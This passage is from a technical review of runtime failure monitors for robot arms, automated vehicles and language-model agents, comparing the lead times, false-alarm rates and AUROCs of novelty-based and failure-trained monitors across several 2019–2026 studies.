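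Raising an alarm when either signal was high caught nearly every failure but also gave false alarms in 95% of successful runs. The alarms came 2% of the way into the run on average, mainly because almost every run triggered one. With a stricter threshold, the same rule caught 93% of failures, gave false alarms in 57% of successful runs, and raised its alarms 20% of the way into the run on average. That might suit a robot working next to people, where missing a failure is worse than interrupting the robot unnecessarily.

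Thresholds with a guarantee on false alarms delayed FIPER's alarms to between 45% and 47% of the maximum run length. According to the paper, these thresholds are better suited to detecting failures than to predicting them.

### Unfamiliar successes and familiar failures

FIPER's simulated tests also provide the most direct evidence on benign novelty in robots, because they include both familiar and altered set-ups. The robots succeeded in roughly 430 runs with altered blocks or targets and failed in roughly 180 runs with familiar ones.

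A monitor that raised an alarm on every run with an altered set-up, and on no others, would catch 77% of the failures but also interrupt 62% of the successes. The table compares the balanced accuracy of this perfect novelty detector, calculated from the success rates, with FIPER's.

| Task | Success, familiar set-up | Success, altered set-up | Flawless novelty detector | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
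| Sorting blocks | 89% | 57% | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks | 60% | 36% | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| PushT | 40% | 29% | 0.56 | 0.71 |

FIPER does better on every task, so its scores must respond to something besides the altered set-up. This fits the paper's finding that the RND and entropy scores were both higher on average in failed runs under familiar conditions than in successful runs under unfamiliar ones. A score based on clusters of past observations separated these two groups less well, and it avoided false alarms in only 24% of successful runs across the five tasks.

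However, "familiar" describes only how a run began. FIPER learned only from successful runs, so a block the robot has just dropped is unlike anything in FIPER's training data, even when the set-up was normal. The error may therefore have caused some of the high scores in familiar runs that failed, and the averages don't show how much of the increase came before the error.

A pure novelty score can do badly, as Agia's box-closing test shows. Three detectors, each using features from a different network, compared camera images with those from successful runs. With altered boxes, all three flagged every run, whether it succeeded or failed. A similar detector did well on PushT, where unfamiliar states happened to coincide with failure.

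### Alarms timed against the error

Liu and colleagues measured the time between the alarm and the start of the failure, which the tests above did not measure. They ran two general-purpose policies, OpenVLA and π0, on ten simulated household tasks. Both policies turn camera images and written instructions into actions. The researchers used a vision-language model to identify where the failure began from frames of each failed run, so the starting points are approximate.

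Their own monitor, ReAP, learns from successful and failed runs that carry only a label for the outcome. It has two parts:

- A detector scores the risk in the current image. In training, the target risk is zero throughout a successful run and rises steadily from zero to one over a failed run.
- A predictor takes the current image and the planned actions, forecasts the detector's features after those actions, and scores the forecast with the same detector.

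An alarm from either part counts. The table gives the average lead time before the failure began, as a share of the run's length. Negative values mean the alarm came after the failure began. Each monitor's average includes only the failures it caught.

| Monitor | Trained on failures? | OpenVLA: lead time | OpenVLA: balanced accuracy | π0: lead time | π0: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
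| ReAP | Yes | +8.1% | 0.77 | +4.5% | 0.87 |
| RND | No | −13.8% | 0.72 | −4.4% | 0.87 |
| Latent-norm score | No | −7.4% | 0.53 | −9.7% | 0.86 |
| FIPER | No | −48.7% | 0.81 | −17.7% | 0.87 |
| Sentinel's consistency check | No | – | – | +7.6% | 0.58 |

FIPER was about as accurate as ReAP, but its alarms came after the failure had begun. On OpenVLA, where failed runs lasted 535 frames, ReAP raised an alarm on average about 43 frames before the failure began, and FIPER about 260 frames after. This comparison puts FIPER at a disadvantage because OpenVLA plans only one action at a time, so the researchers had to construct the batch of plans artificially. FIPER's alarms were still late on π0, which plans in chunks.

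Sentinel's consistency check appears to warn early on π0, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance. A monitor that raises an alarm near the start of almost every run will have a long lead time whenever a run fails. ReAP also raised false alarms. In one test, it did so on 21 of 75 successful OpenVLA runs, compared with 3 of 90 on π0.

Forecasting the consequences of actions seems to explain only a small part of why ReAP warns early. On π0, the predictor's first alarm came 46.1% of the way through a failed run on average, and the detector's came at 46.6%. The training labels mattered far more. When Liu and colleagues gave every moment of a failed run the same label, the detector's average alarm on OpenVLA came at 95% of the run instead of 45%, with missed failures counted as 100%.

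The gain also depended on training on similar tasks. On three tasks left out of training, ReAP's balanced accuracy was only 0.68, even though the researchers had set its thresholds using successful runs of those tasks.

### Reading a frozen world model

Pei, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FARM*, asked whether an existing world model already contains signs of failure. They left the model unchanged and trained a small network of 33,985 parameters to turn the model's internal state into a failure score, which doesn't measure surprise. Training the network requires both successful and failed runs, each labeled only with its outcome.

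In tests on 350 runs of seven simulated tasks, the score had an AUROC of 0.857. Pei and colleagues cut all runs of a task to the same length so that the score couldn't simply reflect run length.

The signs of failure were mostly present before the world model made any prediction. A readout trained on the input to the model's predictor reached an AUROC of 0.831, so the predictive computation added less than three percentage points. The main AUROC uses the highest score over the whole shortened run, so it shows that failing runs can be told apart but not how early this can be done.

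### Forecasting forces before contact goes wrong

*MAIA* (Qiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest lead times before an error. It covers tasks in which touch matters, such as plugging in a cable, wiping a bowl and pressing a switch. A camera may not show that a plug has begun to jam, so the robot arm had a force sensor at the wrist.

MAIA uses a world model trained only on normal stretches of contact. The model predicts the next 50 steps, or about 1.7 seconds, from the planned actions and recent images and forces. A second network then uses this forecast to estimate whether anything will go wrong in that time. MAIA needs far more detailed supervision than the other monitors, because people had to label every video frame as normal or anomalous. The dataset has 2,852 runs of 18 tasks, and 1,817 runs contain at least one anomaly. An anomaly is a local problem such as slipping or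 jamming, and a run can recover from it and succeed.

An event counted as anticipated if a warning began within the 50 steps before it and lasted until it started. On 13 tasks from the training data, MAIA anticipated 46% of events, with a median lead time of 28 steps, or 0.93 seconds. On five new tasks, after training on ten runs of each, it anticipated 41%, with a median of 25.1 steps, or 0.84 seconds. These medians cover only the anticipated events. Counting the others as zero would make both medians zero, because they are more than half of the events in each case.

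Novelty scores did much worse. The latent-norm score anticipated only 14.5% of events on the training tasks, and on the new tasks its balanced accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to harmless variations in speed, contact timing and object position, which look unusual.

They also tried two existing models that estimate how far a task has progressed, Robo-Dopamine and Robometer, without further training. Robo-Dopamine anticipated 35% of events and Robometer 32%, but both had balanced accuracies barely above 0.5. Robometer did better in Liu and colleagues' tests, where it had to separate failed runs from successful ones. Its balanced accuracy there was 0.79 on π0 and 0.69 on OpenVLA. Lack of progress may be useful for detecting that a robot is stuck, but it doesn't reliably predict that a plug is about to jam.

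Without force readings, MAIA's balanced accuracy on the training tasks fell from 0.77 to 0.67. When a robot is wiping a surface, its arm can move exactly as planned and look normal on camera even after the cloth has lost contact with the surface.

Qiao and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose actions. MAIA scores eight plans from the robot's own policy and picks the one with the lowest predicted risk, whereas UNISafe switches to a fallback action. Over 540 trials with each method, this raised the success rate from 52.6% to 61.5%. Success rose most for wiping, from 46.7% to 66.7%, and did not improve for insertion. Choosing among plans is easier than raising an alarm because it needs no threshold, and the monitor only has to rank the plans better than chance.

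## What has been shown on automated vehicles?

A robot arm that drops a block can usually try again, but a car may hit something within a second or two of a mistake. Research on automated vehicles therefore focuses more on how many seconds of warning a monitor gives. Most of this research uses simulators, where crashes hurt no one. ProbGuard warned up to about 16 seconds ahead of violations that experts had defined in advance, whereas most of the monitors below learn only from ordinary driving.

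### Reconstructing the view from the car

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) describes SelfOracle, an early monitor of this kind. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct camera images recorded during normal laps of a simulated track. The monitor averages the reconstruction error over recent frames, so that one odd frame doesn't trigger it, and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold.

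To set θ, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. If F is the cumulative distribution and ε the acceptable false-alarm rate, then

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε).

Unlike conformal calibration, this works only if the errors really follow the chosen curve.

In the tests, three neural networks that steer from camera images drove on three tracks while darkness, rain, snow or fog came and went in 60-second cycles. An alarm counted as a success only if it came within a window of about three seconds that ended at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The table gives false alarms as a share of windows with no crash ahead. DeepRoad is an older method that compares each image with stored ones.

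| Monitor | Target for false alarms | Misbehavior caught | False alarms, altered conditions | False alarms, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 5% | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Variational autoencoder | 1% | 56% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 5% | 72% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 1% | 60% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 5% | 4% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
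| DeepRoad | 5% | 33% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

In normal conditions, the two best autoencoders kept their false-alarm rates near or below the target. In altered conditions, those rates rose to roughly 10% when the target was 5%, and to 5% when it was 1%. Much of the altered driving was new but harmless, such as light rain that the driving networks handled well. Because misbehavior was rare, only 28% of the variational autoencoder's alarms at the 5% target were real. The convolutional autoencoder also met its false-alarm target but missed nearly all misbehavior.

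Performance fell only slightly when the researchers required the alarm to come about six seconds before the misbehavior. They warn that the tracks may partly explain this, because the injected anomalies were designed to grow continuously and smoothly. If rain thickens for half a minute before the car leaves the road, the images are already unusual six seconds before it does, whereas a truck stopped just beyond a bend comes into view with no such build-up.

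### Scoring a plan with several models

A monitor can also score the car's plan instead of its camera view. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained several density models separately on the driving of an expert, in this case a rule-based autopilot in one simulated town. Each model k estimates q_k(y | x), the density of the expert taking path y in scene x. The novelty score is the variance of the log-densities across the models:

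u(y) = Var_k[log q_k(y | x)].

The researchers then built CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks with roundabouts, hills and oddly angled turns, all absent from the models' training data. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and examined the score four seconds before the crash. The variance across models was informative, but the likelihood from a planner with only one model was not.

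The difference probably comes from how a planner chooses its path. With one model, the planner looks for a path to which the model gives a high density. If the model wrongly gives a high density to driving straight across a roundabout, the planner may choose that path, and the same error makes the plan look normal to the monitor. Separately trained models are less likely to have the same error. For example, three models might give a plan log-densities of −2.0, −2.1 and −1.9 at an ordinary junction, and −2, −9 and −14 at a roundabout. The variance would rise from less than 0.01 to about 24, while the first model's score wouldn't change.

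The planner, called robust imitative planning, also uses the ensemble to choose safer paths. One version maximizes the average log-density across the models, and a more cautious version maximizes the lowest log-density from any model. The table gives the share of trips on which the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

| Planner | Odd turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
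|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, average | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, worst case | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The ensemble doubled the success rate on roundabouts, but the car still failed more than half of those trips. An ensemble can reject a path that its models disagree about, but it can't help the planner find a good path if none of the models rates one highly.

### Surprise at other road users

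A car can also meet an unusual situation because somebody else does something unexpected. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023), a paper by researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, measures how surprising such events are with a model that predicts where other vehicles will be.

Suppose a car ahead has its turn signal on. The model gives a 50% chance that it will change lanes, 49% that it will stay in its lane and 1% that it will brake hard. Surprisal would be 0.69 nats even if the car did the likeliest thing and changed lanes. Residual information removes this floor by comparing the actual outcome x with the likeliest one:

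R(x) = log [max P(x′) / P(x)].

A lane change now scores zero, staying in lane scores 0.02 nats and hard braking scores 3.9. Residual information also works for continuous positions. For these, surprisal depends on how finely the road is divided into cells, but residual information uses a ratio, in which the cell size cancels as the cells shrink. The measure still depends on the coordinates, as Le Lan and Dinh's argument implies, though position in meters is a fairly natural choice.

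The second new measure, antithesis, compares an earlier forecast with a later one. Suppose the car drifts toward the next lane and the probabilities change to 98%, 1% and 1%. The Bayesian surprise is 0.62 nats, although a lane change was always likely. Antithesis counts only outcomes that used to be unlikely and have become more likely:

A = ∫_C P(x | y) log [P(x | y) / P(x)] dx,

where y is the new evidence and C contains the outcomes x for which log P(x) was below its average and P(x | y) is greater than P(x). For the lane change, A is zero. If the car's brake lights come on and the probability of hard braking rises from 1% to 90%, A is about 4 nats. Because antithesis compares forecasts of future positions, it can rise as soon as the car starts braking, before the car is far from where the model expected it to be.

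The researchers demonstrated both measures on two events that Waymo's vehicles recorded, a car cutting in and a car stopping abruptly during a right turn. Antithesis was zero more often than Bayesian surprise, as intended. But they chose both events because somebody did something surprising, so the demonstration doesn't measure accuracy, false alarms or lead time before a collision. They also didn't resolve how to filter out surprises that don't matter, such as a nearby car unexpectedly moving into a lane further away.

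### Do the older results hold up?

Newer tests suggest that SelfOracle and the CARNOVEL ensembles worked under rather favorable conditions. In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) report results on Shifts, a dataset of real traffic whose test scenes include new cities and new kinds of weather. Ensembles like those Filos and colleagues used had AUROCs of only 0.51 and 0.52 at separating these scenes from familiar ones, and five models did no better than one. This doesn't directly contradict the CARNOVEL result, because a street in a new city may be easy to drive, whereas all 50 scenes in CARNOVEL led to crashes.

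De Vita and colleagues' own monitor trains an extra network to forecast the second half of a vehicle's recent path from the first half. Both halves are already in the past, so the monitor can check the forecast immediately. Its score is

S = ‖∇_h L‖,

where L is the forecast's loss and h is the input to the network's last layer. The score measures how strongly the loss would respond to a small change in h. It reached an AUROC of 0.71 on Shifts, while the loss itself reached only 0.51. In another dataset, from which the researchers had removed certain maneuvers before training, the gradients were often smaller for unfamiliar paths than for familiar ones. A monitor that treats only large gradients as unfamiliar could therefore miss them.

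The researchers also tested the score as a warning of collisions. They trained the monitor on 10,000 safe simulated trips, then tested it on 1,000 safe trips and 1,000 that ended in a collision, using the score from one second before impact. The table gives AUROCs. The isolation forest is a standard anomaly detector.

| Task | Gradient score | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
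| Intersection | 0.961 | 0.679 | 0.643 |
| Roundabout | 0.958 | 0.911 | 0.851 |

These are strong results for a monitor that learned only from safe driving. One second of hard braking, at 7 m/s², would slow a car from 50 to about 25 km/h, which would make a collision much less severe but often wouldn't prevent it. The researchers fixed the one-second interval in advance, so the test doesn't show when an alarm would first have sounded. Half of the trips ended in a collision, so a larger share of alarms would be false on real roads, where collisions are much rarer.

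*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, September 2026) found a clearer failure of novelty scores. It examined VAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images, and LaneSegNet, which maps nearby lanes. A plan counted as an error if it averaged more than two meters from the human driver's path over three seconds, or if it led to a collision that the human avoided. A map counted as an error if its lanes were off by more than half a meter on average. The table gives AUROCs.

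| Monitor | Planning errors | Map errors |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of camera features | 0.500 | 0.679 |
| Novelty of features in a view from above | 0.526 | 0.729 |
| Trained on labeled errors, using internal features | 0.844 | 0.780 |
| Trained on labeled errors, using outputs | 0.900 | 0.825 |
| Trained on labeled errors, using both | 0.890 | 0.811 |

(For planning, the "outputs" also include the car's speed and other motion data, and the driving command, such as "turn left".)

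Novelty helped somewhat in finding bad maps but was almost useless for finding bad plans. This may be because unfamiliar road layouts are hard to map, while plans more often go wrong in familiar scenes, for instance when the planner misjudges the speed. The monitors trained on labeled errors did much better, and those that used only the network's outputs did at least as well as those with access to its internal features.

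Even the high scores overstate how well these monitors recognize danger. When an error was defined as ending up with the wrong heading, the driving command alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharply curved paths, all the monitors performed close to chance. They were only moderately good at identifying plans that would pass within a meter of another road user, with an AUROC of about 0.70.

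Reconstruction error works better when a fault changes what the camera sees. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) still described an earlier proposal to detect driving anomalies with world models as a conceptual study. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, have since tested a world model on a small physical car, with darkness, blur, a steering fault and delayed processing. They set out to test the common assumption that reconstruction error should miss the steering fault and the delay, because neither changes the camera itself. But both pushed the car off its usual line until the view became unfamiliar, so reconstruction error caught most of these cases too.

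The researchers used the error to lower the confidence of a network that predicts whether the car will stay safe. The average gap between the network's confidence and the actual rate of safe outcomes was 0.116, compared with 0.184 for the best other method. But an alarm that depends on the car leaving its usual line is late. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* recommends monitoring delays and data flow as well as novelty. Checking processing time directly could detect a delay before the car drifts.

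### What failure labels add

The most detailed lead times come from a monitor trained on failures. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran three driving networks on simulated routes and recorded collisions, route deviations, and red-light and stop-sign violations. They labeled the two seconds before each failure as dangerous and trained a small monitor to recognize these periods from the driving network's internal representations of other road users, the car itself and the map.

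The monitor gives each element a risk score ℓ_n and combines all N scores into

g = τ log [(1/N) Σ exp(ℓ_n / τ)],

where τ is usually 1. Suppose one pedestrian scores 8 and 99 other elements score 0. A plain average is 0.08, which hides the pedestrian, but g is about 3.4.

The table shows results on test routes when the monitor raises false alarms on 5% of frames. Only alarms in the last two seconds count. Missed failures count as zero in the third column, and the last column is the third divided by the share of failures flagged.

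| Driving network | Failures flagged | Average lead time, with misses as zero | Average lead time when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 50% | 0.70 s | 1.4 s |
| UniAD | 73% | 1.12 s | 1.6 s |
| VAD | 71% | 1.23 s | 1.7 s |

False alarms on 5% of frames amount to about three seconds in every minute of safe driving. A failure counts as flagged if even one frame in the preceding two seconds triggers an alarm, which can happen by chance. On UniAD, another monitor flagged 49% of failures with an average lead time of 0.65 seconds, even though its AUROC of 0.52 was barely better than guessing. The new monitor's improvement over this one is therefore a better guide to its value than its raw figures.

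The researchers chose the thresholds for the table using the same routes they tested on. On 220 new routes, with thresholds fixed beforehand, the monitor flagged 69% to 72% of failures, with average lead times of 1.07 to 1.18 seconds and false alarms on 2.7% to 6.4% of frames. So the results carry over to new routes, although the driving networks, the simulator and the kinds of failure were the same. Warnings came earlier on routes where the vehicle violated traffic rules or collided with a fixed object than on routes where it collided with a moving road user, perhaps because a guardrail's position is easier to predict than a pedestrian's.

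Liang and colleagues compared their monitor mainly with scores calculated from plans, controls and predicted traffic. Given Advani and colleagues' findings, a monitor trained on the same labels but using only the car's motion and planned path might do as well as Liang's.

### What a car can do after an alarm

An alarm helps only if there is time to respond and the response is safe. SelfOracle's tests used recorded images, so no car reacted to its alarms.

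The least disruptive response to an alarm is to slow down. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, and a false alarm delays the passengers only a little. Slowing is therefore a sensible response to a score that gives many false alarms, except where a slow car would surprise the drivers behind.

The car can also hand control to a simpler system. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes monitors that check a planned path against the predicted movements of nearby road users and switch to a fallback controller if there is a hazard. It also describes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal limits on how a car may move around others. A fallback based on such rules isn't affected by gaps in the main network's training data, but it still depends on the sensors detecting the hazard. If a sensor seems to be at fault, the car can ignore it, as in Zollicoffer and colleagues' simulated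 vehicles.

The car can also ask a person for help. In the adaptive version of Filos and colleagues' planner, the car asks an expert for a path when the variance across its models exceeds a threshold. The car then follows the path and learns from it. On the hardest CARNOVEL tasks, the success rate rose with the number of demonstrations. But the expert was the simulator's autopilot, which can answer immediately. The threshold also came from an analysis of crashes, so this version needed more than normal traces. Filos and colleagues note that the method learns slowly from each example and may forget what it learned earlier.

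The one to two seconds of warning in Liang and colleagues' results is almost certainly too short for a remote operator, who needs time to understand the scene. Warnings that late are useful for automatic braking. Asking an operator for help makes more sense when the car is still several seconds from danger or has already stopped.

Automated vehicles often stop by default when they have no other option, but a stopped car can block an ambulance or cause a crash behind it. It may also be stuck until somebody moves it.

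### When a whole fleet meets the same conditions

Tests usually treat cars one at a time, but cars in a fleet share software, streets and weather. A false-alarm rate of 1% per trip could mean that a few cars stop every day, or that every car stops on one day in a hundred. Conformal calibration doesn't distinguish between these cases.

The second case is much harder to manage if the cars rely on human help. Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks for help once every five hours, and each request takes an operator two minutes. On average about seven operators are busy, so a team of 12 would usually cope. If a storm makes 100 cars ask at once, the last one waits 16 minutes.

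San Francisco had two such days in 2026. On July 4, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo's driverless taxis in the Presidio, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power while waiting and had to be towed. Another was carrying passengers when it drove over a lit firework, but nobody reported an injury.

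On November 18, 2026, several Waymo taxis caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). One car blocked a flooded intersection, and another was disabled elsewhere (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Waymo paused the service at around 11 a.m., and it was still paused at 3 p.m.

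These events don't show how well any novelty monitor works. A car may stop because its software recognizes that the water is too deep, or because the water has already disabled it. Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before the pause. That warning came from weather information, not from a model of the cars' normal behavior, and it let the company act before more cars reached the water.

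## What has been shown on language-model agents?

A language-model agent reads a task and replies with a message or a tool call, which is a written request to run a program such as a web browser, a database query or a file editor. The program returns a result, and the model reads it before choosing the next step. The agent's trace therefore consists of messages, tool calls with their arguments, and results.

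These traces are easy to record, but it is hard to decide what counts as new in them. Suppose a coding agent has deleted temporary files in hundreds of logged runs, and today it deletes the folder that holds a company's only backups. A monitor whose symbols are tool names raises no alarm, because only the argument differs. If each symbol includes the full argument, almost every call is new, because file names and search terms rarely repeat. The cart's engineer had the same problem with corridor cells but could choose an intermediate cell size, while there is no obvious equivalent for grouping file names by meaning.

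Cho and colleagues mostly used tool names as symbols. If a message had no tool call, they used the command or action it contained. If it had none of these, they used the sender's role and the message type. For the coding agent SWE-agent, they sorted 175 different commands into seven categories, such as searching and editing, and ended up with 24 symbols.

### Small automata that accept nearly everything

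The twelve datasets contain between 184 and 8,337 runs each, from agents that fix software bugs, browse websites, operate desktop computers and phones, or answer customers. The automata have between 7 and 43 states. On average, at least 99.7% of steps in held-out runs followed a transition already in the automaton. For SWE-agent, 240 training runs were enough to reach 99%.

This regularity arises because the automaton checks only pairs of neighboring symbols, and the pairs repeat across runs even though 82% of the coding agents' runs follow a unique path. False alarms should therefore be rare as long as the agent's tools and tasks stay the same.

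To test what the automata would reject, the researchers altered real runs by one symbol. Depending on the dataset, the automata rejected 77% to 100% of runs with a replaced symbol and 61% to 98% of runs with a deleted one. They never rejected a run whose end had been cut off, because they accept every beginning of an acceptable run. An agent that stops too soon therefore produces no unknown transition, which is a serious gap if most silent failures are omissions, as *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* found.

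The automata are more useful as a source of features for predicting failure. On nine datasets with outcome labels, Cho and colleagues trained a classifier on how often each run visited each state, how long the messages in that state were, how many errors occurred and how improbable the transitions were. The AUROC was 0.94 for telecom support, 0.90 for web browsing, 0.80 for SWE-agent and 0.70 for SWE-smith, another set of coding runs. It was 0.89 on ATBench, the only dataset labeled for safety instead of success.

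These figures come from whole runs, so they don't measure warning time. With a simpler classifier on SWE-agent, the AUROC was 0.66 after a quarter of the run, 0.73 after half and 0.77 at the end. The classifiers also need labeled failures, so the results don't show how well a model trained only on normal traces would work.

### Failures on familiar transitions

Cho and colleagues also tested several anomaly scores without a trained classifier. The table gives their AUROCs for predicting failure.

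| Score | SWE-agent | SWE-smith |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unknown transitions | 0.563 | 0.406 |
| Unusual amount of time in some states | 0.707 | 0.605 |
| Unusual final state | 0.711 | 0.429 |
| Too much cycling between states | 0.697 | 0.679 |
| All of these and run length | 0.747 | 0.653 |

Unknown transitions hardly help distinguish failed runs from successful ones on SWE-agent, and on SWE-smith they were more common in successful runs. Cycling is more informative on SWE-agent, where failed runs returned to earlier states about 55 times on average and successful ones 25 times. This looks like an agent editing a file, running the tests, getting an error and editing again. Every step in that loop is familiar, so only counting the repetitions can reveal it. In the web-browsing runs, however, successful agents looped more than failing ones, perhaps because finding the right page takes some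 exploring.

In the customer-service datasets, the automata for successful and failed runs were identical, so the two kinds of run differed only in how often they used each transition. In the SWE-agent dataset, successful runs used only 9 of the 25 states and failed runs used all of them, so a monitor fitted only to successes could raise an unknown-state alarm in some failed runs. But the 16 extra states come from rare variants in the agent's output, and this dataset has about five failures for every success. Some of those variants may be missing from the successful runs only because there are fewer successful runs.

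Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, found even fewer unknown transitions. They built automata from labeled runs on four benchmarks and sent every missing transition to a special state that a run can't leave. They replayed the test runs through 84 automata, for a total of about 4.3 million steps. Only 375 steps, fewer than 1 in 10,000, ended in the special state, although about 63% of the test runs were failures.

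AI reviewers also examined 500 failed runs. In 160 runs, the agent stopped with a specific problem unresolved, in 119 it repeated a repair that didn't work, and in 113 it fixed one problem but left another necessary condition unmet. A run could count in several categories, and 147 runs had too little evidence to judge. None of these failures requires a step that is new to the log, so an alarm for unknown transitions would seldom catch them.

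### A monitor that flags almost everything

Cho and colleagues turned the cycling measure into a monitor that runs while the agent works. It raises an alarm when the agent has revisited states too often and has visited a minimum number of different states, or when the agent stays in one state for five steps. The thresholds come from training runs. On SWE-agent, the monitor caught 95.5% of failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. On average, the alarms came 32% of the way through a run.

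This result is less impressive given that 84.3% of the test runs failed. A monitor that flagged every run would catch all the failures and be right 84.3% of the time. Lift accounts for this by dividing the share of alarms that are correct by the share of runs that fail. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| Agent | Failures caught | Alarms that were correct | Average point of alarm | Lift | Successful runs flagged |
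|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 95.5% | 85.9% | 32% | 1.02 | about 84% |
| Airline support | 79.2% | 76.0% | 56% | 1.27 | about 37% |
| Retail support | 60.0% | 31.0% | 63% | 0.95 | about 65% |
| SWE-smith | 100% | 16.0% | 17% | 1.00 | 100% |

Only the airline monitor is clearly better than flagging everything. It would still interrupt more than a third of successful runs, and only after more than half of the run has passed. On retail tasks, the monitor flagged successes slightly more often than failures. A stricter cycling threshold on SWE-agent gave no false alarms in the test but caught only 11.3% of failures.

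Part of the problem may be that these monitors had no definition of a dangerous state. Cho and colleagues also tested ProbGuard, whose household forecasts relied on states that experts had defined as unsafe. These datasets have no such definitions, so Cho and colleagues used the symbols as states and treated those most typical of failed runs as unsafe. ProbGuard's AUROC averaged 0.64 on five datasets, compared with 0.82 for their own classifier. They acknowledge that ProbGuard's strength lies in the expert definitions, and the result suggests that much of its forecasting ability came from them.

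### Learning from how runs end

The monitor in *PrefixGuard* learns from labels but uses much more of each step. It works as follows:

1. It turns each step into a record that includes the tool, its arguments, the result and the status, and represents the record by its weighted word counts.
2. A small network assigns the record to a mixture of 16 or 32 learned event types.
3. A recurrent network updates its summary of the run after each step and estimates the probability that the run will end in failure within H more steps.
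4. The monitor raises an alarm when this estimate passes a threshold, which conformal calibration sets from held-out successful runs with a target of 10% false alarms.

Labeling the training data doesn't require anyone to mark where the agent went wrong. If a run fails at step 20 and the horizon H is 3, steps 17 to 20 are labeled "at risk" and earlier steps "not at risk". With an unlimited horizon, every step of a failed run is labeled "at risk". The labels are based on the end of the run, which may come long after the mistake that caused the failure.

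Huang and colleagues used about 62,000 runs from 17 agent programs and 39 language models. WebArena tests agents on web browsing, τ²-Bench on customer service, TerminalBench on command-line work, and SkillsBench on how well they use written skills. The table gives results for the shortest and unlimited horizons. Lead is the share of the run remaining at the first alarm, averaged over all failed runs, with missed failures counted as zero.

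| Benchmark | H = 3: failures caught | H = 3: lead | H = 3: false alarms | Unlimited: failures caught | Unlimited: lead | Unlimited: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51% | 4% | 7% | 66% | 40% | 9% |
| τ²-Bench | 99.7% | 17% | 12% | 88% | 55% | 11% |
| SkillsBench | 74% | 6% | 9% | 70% | 56% | 10% |
| TerminalBench | 96% | 22% | 10% | 88% | 62% | 11% |

Averaged over all tested horizons, the share of failures the monitor caught ranged from 56% on WebArena to 93% on τ²-Bench. On τ²-Bench, the false-alarm rate exceeded the 10% target at every horizon, which conformal calibration doesn't rule out.

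In one τ²-Bench run, the agent had to restore a customer's picture messages. It called a tool that wasn't available and repeated several repairs, but never changed the phone's network mode, and at step 20 it handed the case over unresolved. The monitor first raised an alarm at step 13, seven steps earlier. That might be enough time for a supervisor to intervene and check the network mode, though none of the tests measured whether intervening would prevent a failure.

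### Why the older detectors warned late

The researchers compared their monitor with four older methods from the analysis of computer logs and business processes. DeepLog predicts each event from the events before it, and its score is the average surprisal. LogBERT hides some events and predicts them. Principal component analysis (PCA) measures how badly a run's event counts fit the main patterns of variation in normal runs. PPM-LSTM, a recurrent network, predicts failure directly. The table gives the range across the four benchmarks, with results for PPM-LSTM and PrefixGuard averaged over horizons.

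| Monitor | Trained on | Failures caught | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogBERT | Successful runs only | 8–15% | 6–12% |
| DeepLog | Successful runs only | 18–56% | 5–8% |
| PCA | Successful runs only | 41–100% | 3–8% |
| PPM-LSTM | Outcome labels | 32–99% | 3–11% |
| PrefixGuard | Outcome labels | 56–93% | 15–39% |

LogBERT barely distinguished failed runs from successful ones. On both τ²-Bench and TerminalBench, it flagged 10.5% of the failed runs and 9.7% of the successful ones. PCA caught every failure on three of the benchmarks, but its average lead was only 4% to 8% of the run. On TerminalBench, where runs average 37 steps, that is one or two steps before the end. Perhaps failed runs on these benchmarks end with a distinctive step that shows up immediately in the event counts. If so, PrefixGuard's high detection rates there are less impressive than its longer leads.

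The first three detectors learned only from successes, so comparing them with PrefixGuard doesn't show that PrefixGuard's design is better. PPM-LSTM is a fairer comparison because it had the same outcome labels as PrefixGuard. It still warned nearly as late as the other three, so labels alone can't explain PrefixGuard's advantage. PPM-LSTM received only each tool's name and status, and much of the useful evidence seems to be in the arguments and result text it didn't receive.

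The order of the steps mattered less. Huang and colleagues also tested a simple network that averaged the word counts of all the steps so far, ignoring their order. It ranked risky moments better than the recurrent monitor in 15 of 24 settings, including most of those with long horizons. The recurrent monitor's clearest gains were at short horizons on WebArena and SkillsBench.

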